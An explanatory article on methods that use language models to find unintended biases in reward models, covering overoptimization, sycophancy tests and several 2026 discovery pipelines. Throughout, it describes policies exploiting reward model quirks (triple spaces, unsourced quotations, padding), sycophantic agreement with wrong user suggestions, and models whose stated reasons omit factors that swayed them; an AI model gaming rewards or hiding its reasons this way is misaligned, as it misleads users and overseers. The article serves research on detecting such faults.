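# Using language models to discover unknown biases in reward models

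## Reward models and the biases nobody thought to test for

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, which estimates how good a person would find the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a late stage of language model training. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers use a reward model because training needs far more scores than people can supply.

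A reward model's scores only approximate human judgement, and some of the errors are systematic. Reward models have favoured padding, bullet points and agreement with the user. Researchers mostly found such biases by suspecting them first and then building a test for each. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to propose possible biases. They found, among other biases, that a leading open reward model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words.

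### Where the faults come from

A reward model learns from comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt x and two responses, of which an annotator preferred one, y⁺, to the other, y⁻. The usual method rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts the gap between two rewards into the probability that the first response wins. With r for the reward and σ for the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, state the loss that training minimises as

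$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

If the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other response, the predicted probability that it wins is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the model scores it 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

The formula doesn't account for the annotator's reasons, so a model can lower its loss by rewarding any property that appears more often in preferred responses, whether or not that property influenced the choice. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such properties in 2,500 comparisons from a collection that underlies many open reward models. When only one of the two responses had a list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then built test pairs that varied five such features.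 On those pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's.

A policy trained against the reward model inherits these errors, and often magnifies them. Training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, for moving away from the starting policy π_ref. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the policy that would be optimal under this objective:

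$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

If two responses differ only in a feature that earns a bonus of 0.3, and β is 0.1 (both numbers are invented), optimal training multiplies the odds of the response with the feature by e³, or about 20. But a response that the starting policy would almost never write stays rare even after a twentyfold boost, which is why Wang and colleagues warn that a policy may never learn some of the faults in its reward model.

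Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), measured overoptimization in a synthetic setting where a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for the human annotators. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the distance (measured as KL divergence) and then fell, while the score it was trained on kept rising. More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), derived an upper bound on the achievable gain that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and their experiments fitted it closely. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million would raise that bound by roughly a tenth. Finding and correcting individual faults is therefore attractive.

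### What a prepared list finds and misses

The best-known biases in reward models are preferences for length, formatting such as lists and bold type, sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) and overconfidence. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for much the same biases, as well as for biases involving answer position and the writing styles of particular language models.

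Fein and colleagues tested for length bias using school mathematics problems, where an answer can be longer without being more or less correct. Each problem had a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded correct one (477 words). A reward model unaffected by length should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or padded. The oldest of the five models picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models picked it less often, and padding could make them score a correct answer below an incorrect one that it would otherwise have beaten. Fein and colleagues link this to training data that developers had curated to remove the earlier preference for length.

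The reward models' accuracy also fell, by 22.6% on average, when a correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty. To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues took only questions that a reward model got right on its own and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.

Testing for a prepared list of biases shows the size and direction of each effect and allows comparisons between models. It can also use questions with known answers, which avoids disputes over which response was better. But a clean result on every item would not rule out biases involving other features. None of Fein and colleagues' tests varied the spacing, for example, and one of the five models they tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, is the model in which Wang and colleagues found the triple-space bias.

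Correcting a known bias can also worsen one that nobody tested for. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small policy against that same Skywork model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. Responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone. Accuracy fell on open-ended trivia questions but held steady on multiple-choice ones. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes. Someone who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the correction had worked.

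Some biases are so odd that developers are unlikely to think of testing for them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A safety researcher who had seen the word a few times asked for it to be included in an internal check. Only some months and model versions later did OpenAI find the cause, which was that a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, but the habit had spread to answers without it. People noticed this bias because goblins are conspicuous, but a preference for, say, a particular kind of unsourced quotation might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

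### A definition that a program can check

An automatic search needs a criterion it can compute for any feature that can be described in words. Wang and colleagues start from counterfactual pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, only in whether they have a feature A. Comparing responses to the same prompt matters because Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between their rewards, and the overall level of reward can vary from prompt to prompt.

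The first quantity is the reward difference, the average over prompts x and pairs i of the score with the feature minus the score without it:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[R(x, y^i_{A=1}) - R(x, y^i_{A=0})\big]$$

A positive value shows that the reward model favours the feature, which may be quite proper. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the models they tested preferred the more structured version of an answer in 89.5% of cases, yet structure was also where their reward models disagreed with people least, in about 15% of cases. People like lists too. So a second quantity has to bring in what people want, and because human ratings are expensive, Wang and colleagues use a strong language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a reference judge. The judge sees both responses, and J(x, y, y′) is 1 if it prefers y, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers y′. The average is the judge win rate:

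$$J(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\,J\big(x, y^i_{A=1}, y^i_{A=0}\big)$$

A feature is a bias of the reward model if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5. Suppose the feature is "ends with a proverb" and there are four pairs, with invented scores:

| Pair | Reward with proverb | Reward without | Difference | Judge prefers | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.4 | +0.7 | without | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | −0.3 | without | 0 |
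| 3 | 4.6 | 3.4 | +1.2 | tie | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.8 | +0.4 | with | 1 |

Here R(A) = 2.0/4 = 0.5 and J(A) = 1.5/4 = 0.375, so the proverb counts as a bias. If the judge had preferred the proverb in pair 3, J(A) would have been exactly 0.5 and the proverb would not have counted. Four pairs are too few to be conclusive, and real searches use many more, along with significance tests.

R(A) averages the sizes of reward differences, so a few large gains can outweigh many small losses, whereas J(A) counts votes. Both depend on the prompts. Wang and colleagues measured a reward difference for list formatting of 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts and 2.30 on requests for how-to guides.

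The weak point is the reference judge. The definition picks out features on which the reward model and the judge disagree, but such a feature is a bias only if the judge agrees with people. Wang and colleagues expect any sufficiently capable and well-aligned judge to do so, and they print example pairs to show that the features they found are plainly unwanted. Their expectation is reasonable for triple spaces but less so for sycophancy. The language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges, all older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the sycophantic response in roughly 75 to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. With a judge like that, J(A) for sycophancy would be well above 0.5, and the search would discard the feature.

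### The rival definition: responses as they come

There is a more obvious way to measure what a reward model favours: collect ordinary responses, sort them by whether they have the feature, and compare the average rewards. Wang and colleagues set this out as an alternative. With π for the policy that writes the responses, it reads

$$R_{\text{natural}}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(x,y) \mid A(y)=1] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(x,y) \mid A(y)=0]\big]$$

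Comparing the average rewards of responses with and without a feature requires no rewriting and uses text that a policy really produces. The researchers rejected this method because the averages are hard to estimate when the feature is rare. One feature in their final set, a brief unsourced quotation from an official, appeared in 1.6% of ordinary responses. If rewards had a standard deviation of 4, a figure chosen for illustration, estimating the average for responses with the feature to within a standard error of 0.1 would take 1,600 of them, and finding that many would mean collecting about 100,000 responses. Triple spaces appeared in 0.0% of responses, so no realistic sample would be large enough.

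A larger sample would not fix the other problem, which is that features are correlated. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, give the example of a data set in which the most negative responses also contain more typos. Comparing the average reward of positive and negative responses then measures the effect of typos along with that of sentiment, and can show a large effect of sentiment even if the reward model ignores it. Counterfactual pairs aim to measure how the reward changes when only one feature changes, though rewriting responses to create the pairs introduces errors.

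OpenAI's goblin audit was a natural comparison of this kind. It compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task without them, and the Nerdy reward favoured the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the data sets. By then the words were common enough for the method to work. But answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness, so the comparison alone cannot show how much of the extra reward was due to the creature words.

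### The common pipeline

The searches share a basic plan. A language model, the proposer, suggests candidate features in words, usually after reading examples of the text that the target model (the model under investigation) scores or judges. A second model, the rewriter, edits existing texts to add or remove one feature at a time, producing counterfactual pairs. The target model scores or judges both texts in each pair, and the program computes how much the feature changed the result. It discards features that have no reliable effect or whose effect looks legitimate, and keeps the rest as confirmed features, preferably after a further check on data held out from the search. Some versions send the confirmed features back to the proposer for another round.

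Five systems published in 2026 follow this plan, but only two, RewardExplainer and the system by Wang and colleagues, investigate reward models. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) targets language models acting as judges, which read two answers and name the better one. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) targets language models that make decisions about people, and its rewriter edits the application instead of a response. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) targets text classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first stages of their system on a set of preference comparisons for reward models, but without a reward model, so those results show only patterns in the data.

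These systems also differ in how they define an unwanted feature. BiasScope uses questions with objectively correct answers and keeps a feature if adding it to the wrong answer raises the judge's error rate. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" descriptively, for any systematic shift in decisions, and report those that the model's written reasoning does not cite as a reason. RewardExplainer first identifies which features change the reward, then keeps those that look unrelated to quality. Results from one system therefore do not carry over directly to another.

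| System | Date | Target | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search, Wang and colleagues | February 2026 | Reward model (Skywork-V2-8B) | Proposes features, keeps those with high R(A) and low J(A), and varies the survivors over several rounds |
| BiasScope, Lai and colleagues | February 2026 | Judges (seven open language models) | Draws candidates from the judge's explanations of its own mistakes and keeps those that raise its error rate |
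| Unverbalized-bias pipeline, Arcuschin and colleagues | February 2026 | Decision-making models (seven language models on hiring, loans and university admissions) | Finds factors that change decisions without appearing as reasons in the model's explanation |
| UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava | August 2026 | Text classifiers (BERT and RoBERTa) | Writes each candidate as an executable true/false test, then edits the feature out to see whether the prediction moves |
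| RewardExplainer, He and colleagues | September 2026 | Reward models (three) | Uses the score changes from added and removed features to train a reusable model that proposes explanations |

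## How a language model proposes candidate features

Most of the language model's suggestions can be wrong, because later steps test every candidate. But those steps can test only the features the model suggests, and each test costs money. So the suggestions should be varied, with few duplicates, and each feature should be precise enough to add to a response or remove from it.

Researchers used language models to describe differences between collections of text before they applied the method to reward models. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong et al., 2022) gave a language model samples from two collections and had it complete a sentence about how they differed. A second model checked each description against more samples, and the best descriptions were those that held much more often in one collection than in the other. *Goal Driven Discovery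 of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong et al., 2023) added a statement of what the user wanted to learn, such as how the side effects of two drugs differ. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap et al., 2024) applied the idea to responses from different language models to look for differences in style. To search for reward model biases, researchers can compare high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones and treat the differences as candidate features.

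### Responses sorted by reward

Wang and colleagues searched one topic at a time because a reward model's preferences can change with the topic. They wrote 20 topic descriptions, such as "User asks the assistant to draft a workplace email", and had language models invent scenarios for each topic and then prompts for each scenario. They chose synthetic prompts after finding it hard to extract coherent, non-toxic groups of prompts from public chat logs.

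The responses come from a uniform mixture of six open models, which range from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The researchers sample at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the text more varied. This helps because a proposer is unlikely to notice a feature that none of the responses has. The drawback of the mixture is that a 72-billion-parameter model writes differently from a 1-billion-parameter one in many ways at once, so any habit of the larger model can look like a reason for its higher rewards.

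For each prompt, the proposer reads several responses in order of reward and returns a fixed number of candidate features. Wang and colleagues ask for features that are atomic (a single property) and general enough to appear in other responses. They discourage features that would take major rewriting to add or remove, since that would change much else about the response.

They also reverse the rewards. The program subtracts each reward from the highest in its group, so the response that the reward model scored highest appears to have the lowest score, and the proposer has to find features that are more common in low-scoring responses. This is meant to direct the proposer towards faults. If it were asked why some responses scored well, it would probably list virtues such as clarity, and the reference judge would then reject most of them. This is plausible, but the researchers' experiments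 compare search depths, not prompt wordings, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Wang and colleagues also do not tell the proposer that it is helping to find biases in reward models, because they want to avoid nudging it towards known biases. Descriptions of length bias and sycophancy are common in the text that language models learn from.

### Four answers and the candidates they suggest

Suppose the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" and the reward model has scored four answers. The answers and scores here are invented.

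| Answer | Reward | Score shown to the proposer |
|---|---|---|
| A. "Great question! Blot the stain, cover it with salt and rinse it in cold water. As one laundry expert says, 'speed is everything'. Hope this helps!" | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| B. "Blot the stain, cover it with salt and rinse it in cold water. As one laundry expert says, 'speed is everything'." | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| C. "Blot the stain, then soak the shirt in cold water and vinegar. Hope this helps!" | 1.9 | 2.2 |
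| D. "Blot the stain and wash the shirt in cold water." | 0.8 | 3.3 |

A proposer looking for what sets the low-scoring answers apart might return these candidates:

| Candidate | Found in | Specific enough to test? |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes an expert without naming them | A, B | Yes. A rewriter can add or delete one sentence. |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | A, C | Yes, although the ranking gives it only weak support. |
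| Recommends salt | A, B | It is precise, but of no use outside stain removal. |
| Opens with praise and ends with good wishes | A | No. These are two features, and either could account for a change in reward. |
| Sounds untrustworthy | A, B, arguably | No. Readers would disagree, and the rewriter would have to guess what to change. |
| Is longer | A, then B | It is measurable, but a longer answer usually has more content too. |

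Length fits the ranking best, since the answers have 26, 21, 15 and 10 words. But a search like Wang and colleagues' is poorly suited to testing length, because their standard instructions require the rewriter to keep it about the same. Fixed tests, such as Fein and colleagues' padded mathematics answers, work better for length.

The quotation is the most promising candidate, but four answers are little evidence. If a feature appears in two of the four answers and has no effect on the reward, it will still be in the two highest-scoring answers one time in six, because there are six ways to choose two answers from four. A proposer that considers dozens of features will nearly always find some that fit by luck.

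Wang and colleagues pool the suggestions from many prompts on a topic, group those with similar meanings, and keep one from each group. This leaves 64 candidates to test.

### Inputs without the target's answers

Arcuschin and colleagues give their proposer much less information. It receives only the job, loan and university applications, not the target models' decisions.

To choose the applications, the researchers convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. They sort the embeddings into 10 clusters and take three applications from each, so that the sample isn't made up entirely of the most common kind. These 30 applications are roughly 1 to 2% of each data set. Proposing features takes so few requests that Arcuschin and colleagues could use the most capable model available to them, OpenAI's o3, at negligible cost. They used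 the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite applications, which is a much larger job.

The proposer is not shown the decisions, so it cannot fit its candidates to them. If it had seen them, some candidates would have described chance patterns, such as a feature that happened to appear in the top two answers. A test that reused those decisions could then have wrongly counted such a pattern as a bias. The tests use between 766 and 2,500 applications per candidate. Wang and colleagues show their proposer the rewards, so they need held-out prompts for the same protection.

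The drawback is that the applications don't show where the target model goes wrong, so the proposer has to rely on general knowledge of what might sway such decisions. This knowledge is very useful for hiring and lending, which people have studied for decades. The proposer suggested gender, race and religion, but also Spanish fluency and the formality of an applicant's writing. A proposer for reward models would have less to draw on. In the equivalent design, it would see responses without their rewards, and it seems unlikely to suggest triple spaces from those alone.

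The suggestions also varied between runs. The proposer suggested some candidates in the run for one target model but not in the run for another, even though it had seen neither model's behaviour. A missing result for a model can therefore mean that nobody tested the feature on it.

Arcuschin and colleagues instruct the proposer to describe each feature and explain how to add it to an application, how to remove it, and how to tell whether a target model's response cites it as a reason. These explanations make a broad idea testable. "Gender", for example, can mean swapping "he" for "she", changing the first name from Neil to Neila, or putting "male" before a job title, and the target model may respond differently to each change. In the pipeline of Wang and colleagues, the rewriter receives only the description and has to determine how to apply it.

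### The target's mistakes and its explanations of them

For BiasScope, Lai and colleagues start from RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons in which people have verified which response is better. A larger language model, which they call the teacher, serves as both rewriter and proposer. In the main experiments it is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Each round of discovery has four steps:

1. The teacher rewrites the worse response in each comparison so that it appeals to a known bias, drawn at random from a library, while keeping its final answer the same.
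2. The judge chooses between the responses and gives its reasoning. The program keeps only the cases in which the judge chose the worse one.
3. The judge receives its own reasoning back and must explain the choice more fully, comparing the strengths and weaknesses of the two responses. The prompt contains no hint that the choice was wrong.
4. The teacher reads the question, the responses, the choice and both explanations. It decides whether a cognitive bias caused the mistake and, if so, returns a name and a definition.

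The library begins with seven biases. Five are preferences for length, position, authoritative sources, a particular emotional tone and text labelled as revised. The other two are reacting to the names of well-known AI models and overlooking faulty reasoning behind a correct conclusion. Adding these biases to responses produces more mistakes to study, and the explanations may reveal preferences other than the one the teacher added.

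Lai and colleagues tested whether the third step, the further explanation, helped BiasScope find more biases. BiasScope found 27 biases in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this step and 25 without it. For the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the figures were 48 and 43. These are gains of 8% and 12%, on two small models, and the extra named biases may not be distinct faults. The smaller model's list includes elaboration bias, specificity bias and content bias, which are all largely preferences for detail, so a few extra names could be further versions of biases already listed.

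The amount of data made a larger difference. In a single round on another set of about 9,000 comparisons, a quarter of the data yielded 12 biases in Mistral-7B-Instruct and the full set yielded 27. For two other judges, the number rose less, from 11 to 21 and from 14 to 22.

Explanations can direct the teacher to a phrase or quality that led the judge to favor a response. But Arcuschin and colleagues found that models often leave out factors that changed their decisions, so a method that relies on explanations may miss the biases that are hardest to see. The method also cannot be used on a reward model that returns only a number, though it would suit generative reward models, which write an assessment before giving a score.

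The wording of the prompt also affects which biases the teacher proposes. Lai and colleagues ask for a "cognitive bias", and many of the names the teacher returns come from psychology, such as confirmation bias, hindsight bias and moral licensing. Some of the definitions describe a mistake by the judge rather than a property of the response. "Algorithm misidentification bias", for example, comes from a case in which the judge mistook two simple programs for the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method of finding prime numbers. It is unclear how a rewriter could add this bias to a response.

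The prompt also includes length bias as an example of the output format, with an instruction not to reuse the example's content. In one experiment, Lai and colleagues replaced the seven starting biases with five social ones, such as gender and racial stereotypes, and ran one round on three judges. Length bias appeared on the list for all three, with its definition copied word for word from the example. Its presence there is weak evidence that the teacher discovered it, though length may well have affected these judges.

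The teacher model named almost no social biases. Lai and colleagues suggest that social biases have little effect on these judges, but the teacher may have named so few because it was asked for cognitive biases. That possibility makes Wang and colleagues' decision not to tell their proposer what it was for seem sensible.

### Rules that run as code

In the three designs above, candidates are descriptions in ordinary language, and a person or another model has to decide whether a response fits them. UNMASK requires every candidate to include a line of Python that returns true or false for any text.

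Ravuru and Srivastava developed the system mainly for natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). The proposer, GPT-4o, reads 40 examples at a time without their labels and returns up to five patterns. The batches are small because language models are more likely to invent patterns when the prompt is very long. Withholding the labels keeps the proposer from building its suggestions around the correct answers.

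The language model gives a description, a category, a brief justification and code for each pattern. The categories are lexical (particular words), structural (such as length or punctuation) and relational (a comparison between the two texts). No later step uses the category, but asking for it made the suggestions more diverse in preliminary experiments. The prompt also specifies that patterns should use exact words or thresholds, recur across several examples, and be irrelevant to the task.

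One of the resulting rules, without its safeguard for empty premises, is:

```python
len(re.findall(r'\w+', hypothesis)) > len(re.findall(r'\w+', premise)) * 1.5
```

The rule returns true if the hypothesis has more than one and a half times as many words as the premise. For example, it returns true for the premise "A man is sleeping" and the hypothesis "A tired man is sleeping on a bench in the park", because the premise has 4 words and the hypothesis has 11, which is more than 6. In the training data, hypotheses that satisfy the rule are more likely than others to be neutral, perhaps because a long hypothesis tends to include details that the premise neither confirms nor contradicts.

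Generated code may not match its description. UNMASK therefore runs each rule on the examples it was based on, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, compares the results with the description. If they do not match, GPT-4o rewrites the code, for up to two rounds. On the inference task, 301 of 395 candidates passed this check.

The main advantage of code is consistency, because a rule gives the same result on the same text every time. Running it on thousands of texts also takes very little compute. Language models are less reliable. Ravuru and Srivastava tested three of them on ten features that a program could detect exactly. The best model matched the program 93.9% of the time, but only 84.8% of the time on features that combined several conditions. The weakest matched it 58.2% of the time on those features.

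Code also lets a reader see exactly what a feature detects, even when that differs from its label. For example, one rule for film reviews is meant to find "favorite" in a negative context. Its code checks for the word "favorite" and for any of several negative terms, including "no". But it matches the letters "no" anywhere in the review, even inside words like "know" and "another". Almost any full-length review passes that second check, so in practice the rule detects little more than the word "favorite". The automatic check missed this error, which anyone who reads Python could find in the code.

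The system cannot detect features that depend on meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it misses biases involving topic or style. Of the features that Wang and colleagues found, triple spaces would be easy to write as code. An unsourced quotation from an official would be harder, because a rule could look for quotation marks but could not reliably tell who was speaking or whether a source was missing. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first stages of UNMASK to six subsets of preference comparisons, the subset on following precise instructions produced 95 candidates but no significant pattern. They could not tell whether the subset had no such patterns or only patterns that their rules could not express.

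### Removing duplicates

A proposer that reads many small batches will suggest the same feature many times. Rewriting and scoring duplicates is wasted work, and including them makes the correction for multiple testing stricter than it needs to be. Duplicates can also make the reward model seem to have more biases than it does.

The simplest way to remove duplicate candidates is to compare their descriptions. Ravuru and Srivastava removed exact copies, then merged candidates whose descriptions had very similar embeddings. This cut the candidates for the inference task from 625 to 395, and those for a task on toxic online comments from 1,695 to 506. Wang and colleagues instead had a language model group the candidates by meaning, which they found more accurate than embeddings for lists the size of theirs. Embeddings can place "ends with a question" close to "ends with an exclamation", although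 the two might affect a reward model's scores very differently.

Rules written as code can also be compared by which texts they match. The usual measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of texts that satisfy both rules divided by the number that satisfy at least one. If "over 300 words" is true of 40 responses and "over 350 words" is true of 30 of those 40, the similarity is 30/40, or 0.75. UNMASK merges two rules only if their Jaccard similarity and the similarity of their own text are both high enough. After the code check, merging reduced the inference candidates from 301 to 172 and the toxicity candidates from 418 to 223.

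Requiring both kinds of similarity keeps rules that have similar descriptions but pick out different texts, though it also keeps some duplicates. In a set of short film reviews, one rule checked for words such as "cheap" and "lazy" and another for words such as "awful" and "horrible". They picked out the same reviews in the validation data, but Ravuru and Srivastava's system kept both because their descriptions differed too much.

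BiasScope's teacher model checks whether each candidate bias is new by comparing it with those already in the library on the underlying idea, the circumstances that trigger the bias and the decisions it affects. Even so, the list for Qwen3-8B includes both "educational value bias" and "educational bias", each defined as a preference for more instructive answers over concise ones.

Arcuschin and colleagues keep some overlapping candidate features on purpose. Their hiring results include six versions of gender bias, because changing a pronoun and changing a first name may have different effects. This justifies testing the versions separately, but not counting them as six biases.

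Merging candidate features too broadly can hide biases. If a program combined "spelling mistakes" and "extra spaces" into "typographical errors", it could miss that a reward model penalised the first and rewarded the second.

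## Building test pairs and measuring the effect

After merging duplicates, the search has a list of descriptions of features that might affect the reward. To test each one, a rewriter edits real responses so that they show the feature, and the target model scores the versions with and without it. The quality of the edits limits how accurately this comparison measures the feature's effect.

### From a description to a reward difference

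One candidate that Wang and colleagues tested was a brief, uncited quotation attributed to a named official or agency. It came from prompts about plausible but made-up events. One user asked whether an update to the video game Elden Ring had secretly let PlayStation and PC players play together. In the original response, a single sentence, the model said it couldn't verify this. The rewriter kept the sentence and added that FromSoftware, the game's developer, had stated "No crossplay changes."

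The rewriter receives the prompt, the original response and a description of the feature, and has to make a "minimal, targeted" change. The new response must show the feature and make sense on its own, without mentioning the original or the feature. The rewriter also gets a list of things to hold constant, which by default includes only approximate length, style and tone. For tests of formatting, such as bold type, the researchers added factual content and all other formatting to the list.

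The researchers also instruct the rewriter not to correct mistakes, remove harmful content or make other improvements unless the feature requires it. Five of the six models that wrote the original responses have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so a more capable rewriter could easily improve the text while adding the feature, and the reward model might then reward the improvement. Any general bonus from rewriting is probably small, though, because five of the seven formatting features tested on a broad mixture of prompts lowered the average reward, emoji by as much as 2.20.

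In principle, the rewriter should produce two versions of each response, one with the feature and one without. Wang and colleagues save money by using the original as the version without it, since most originals lack the feature. This works well for the quotation, which is rare, but less well for common features. Another candidate feature was praising vigilance as responsible scepticism, and 33.1% of the original responses to users who wanted support for a conspiracy theory already did this. In those pairs both versions have the feature, so the average understates its effect.

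The reward model scores both versions, and the program averages the differences over roughly 250 responses for each rewriter. The quotation raised the reward by an average of 1.29, 1.24 and 1.10 with the three rewriters. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1.2 corresponds to a predicted 77% chance that the version with the quotation is preferred.

### When an edit changes more than the feature

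The Elden Ring edit added a quotation, but it also answered a question that the original declined to answer. In another pair, the original said that it could not provide information about specific newspaper articles, and the rewriter appended a denial from an invented editor-in-chief called Jane Doe. A reward model that scored any answer above a non-answer would score both edited versions higher, even if quotations had no effect on its scores. In a later test of invented details, Wang and colleagues told the rewriter to preserve whether a response refuses or complies, but the default list doesn't include this.

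Length is also hard to hold constant, because many of the original responses were bare refusals. For prompts asking for help with unethical behaviour, one candidate was describing the mistakes that get people caught. In one pair, adding this lengthened a refusal from 5 words to 29 and made it closer to advice.

Some features are almost impossible to isolate. Arcuschin and colleagues tried to test whether language models favour longer résumés. On average, their rewriter made the long versions 4.9% longer than the originals and the short versions 34.9% shorter. It shortened résumés by cutting accomplishments and occasionally whole jobs, so a model that preferred the long versions might simply have preferred the better-qualified candidate.

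### The same feature from three rewriters

Wang and colleagues repeated their final measurements with rewriting models from three companies, reasoning that different models would make different unintended changes. The table shows the average reward difference for six of their 17 final candidates and the share of responses that had the feature before and after rewriting.

| Feature | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Present before | Present after |
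|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | 1.27 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.0% | 99.2% |
| Unsourced quotation from an official | 1.29 | 1.24 | 1.10 | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional | 2.80 | 3.20 | 2.46 | 6.0% | 99.9% |
| Terms from cognitive psychology | 2.22 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 13.3% | 96.4% |
| A silent or natural-sound version of each video idea | 3.06 | 2.01 | 0.01 | 0.0% | 99.5% |
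| Long, multi-sentence bullets | 6.37 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 29.7% | 77.3% |

A rewriter has almost nothing to decide when adding triple spaces, and the three results are close, so the spaces themselves probably caused the higher reward.

The long bullets came from prompts asking for TikTok ideas, and the results differ between rewriters by far more than chance would explain. The 95% confidence interval is 6.37 ± 0.83 for GPT-5 mini and 0.27 ± 0.70 for Claude Haiku. The instructions conflict, since the bullets have to become long while the response stays about the same length. A rewriter can merge short lines into paragraphs without changing the content, or it can write extra sentences. Perhaps GPT-5 mini added more material than the others and the reward model gave its responses higher scores for that. Whatever the reason, 6.37 measures the effect of what GPT-5 mini does when asked for long bullets.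 The average of the three results, 2.54, doesn't describe any of them well, and the feature failed the researchers' rule for combining rewriters.

GPT-5 mini produced the largest gain for 12 of the 17 candidates, compared with about six expected if the rewriters were interchangeable. It was also the only rewriter Wang and colleagues used during the search, to save money. The search therefore favoured candidates that scored well when GPT-5 mini added them, including any whose gains came from the way that model rewrites text. GPT-5 mini may also make larger edits. Both explanations are reasons to distrust a result from a single rewriter.

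Agreement between rewriters makes it unlikely that the effect comes from one rewriter's habits, but it can't show that the description has identified the cause. The quotation gave nearly the same gain with all three rewriters. However, any rewriter that has to add an official's statement to a refusal is likely to supply an answer in the process, and that answer could explain the gain.

### Checking the pairs

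Wang and colleagues ran four checks on their pairs. In the simplest, GPT-5 mini judged whether the edited responses had the feature. For 16 of the 17 candidates, more than 90% did. The exception was long bullets, at 77.3%. Since 29.7% of the originals already had long bullets, rewriting raised their frequency by only 48 percentage points. If long bullets added 2 points to the reward and nothing else changed, the measured difference would be about 1. This check doesn't detect other changes the rewriter made.

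They also compared rewriters response by response. Across 4,320 responses, the correlations between the reward differences from two rewriters were 0.51, 0.51 and 0.53. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because both differences subtract the score of the same original. If that original scores unusually low, both rewrites look like improvements. If the feature had no effect and each version's score were a shared value plus independent noise of the same size, the correlation would be exactly 0.5.

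Comparing the full distribution of reward differences for each feature is more informative. The researchers did this for four features. The three rewriters produced almost identical distributions for triple spaces, but detectably different ones for claims that the assistant learns continuously.

In another check, GPT-5 mini graded pairs from 1 to 10 on whether they differed only in the intended feature. It gave a 9 or 10 to 95% of Claude Haiku's edits, 97% of Grok's and 99% of its own. Finally, a language model guessed which feature the rewriter had added in each of 255 pairs. A second model rated 93% of the guesses as essentially or exactly right.

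The guessing test rules out edits in which another change stands out more than the feature, but it can miss a smaller change made at the same time. A grader might also treat the answer inside a quotation as part of the quotation. Both checks rely on a language model's sense of which differences matter, and the reason for the search is that a reward model may respond to differences that seem trivial.

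Arcuschin and colleagues use a similar grader but discard candidate features whose pairs score badly. GPT-5.2 reads up to 100 pairs for each feature and rates them from 1 (not a valid comparison) to 5 (only the feature changed). They keep a feature if at least 75% of its pairs score 4 or 5. This removed 235 of 556 features, or 42%. The share removed was 65% for hiring, where changing a résumé often changes the applicant's qualifications, and 20% for loans, where the rewriter could often change a single number or sentence.

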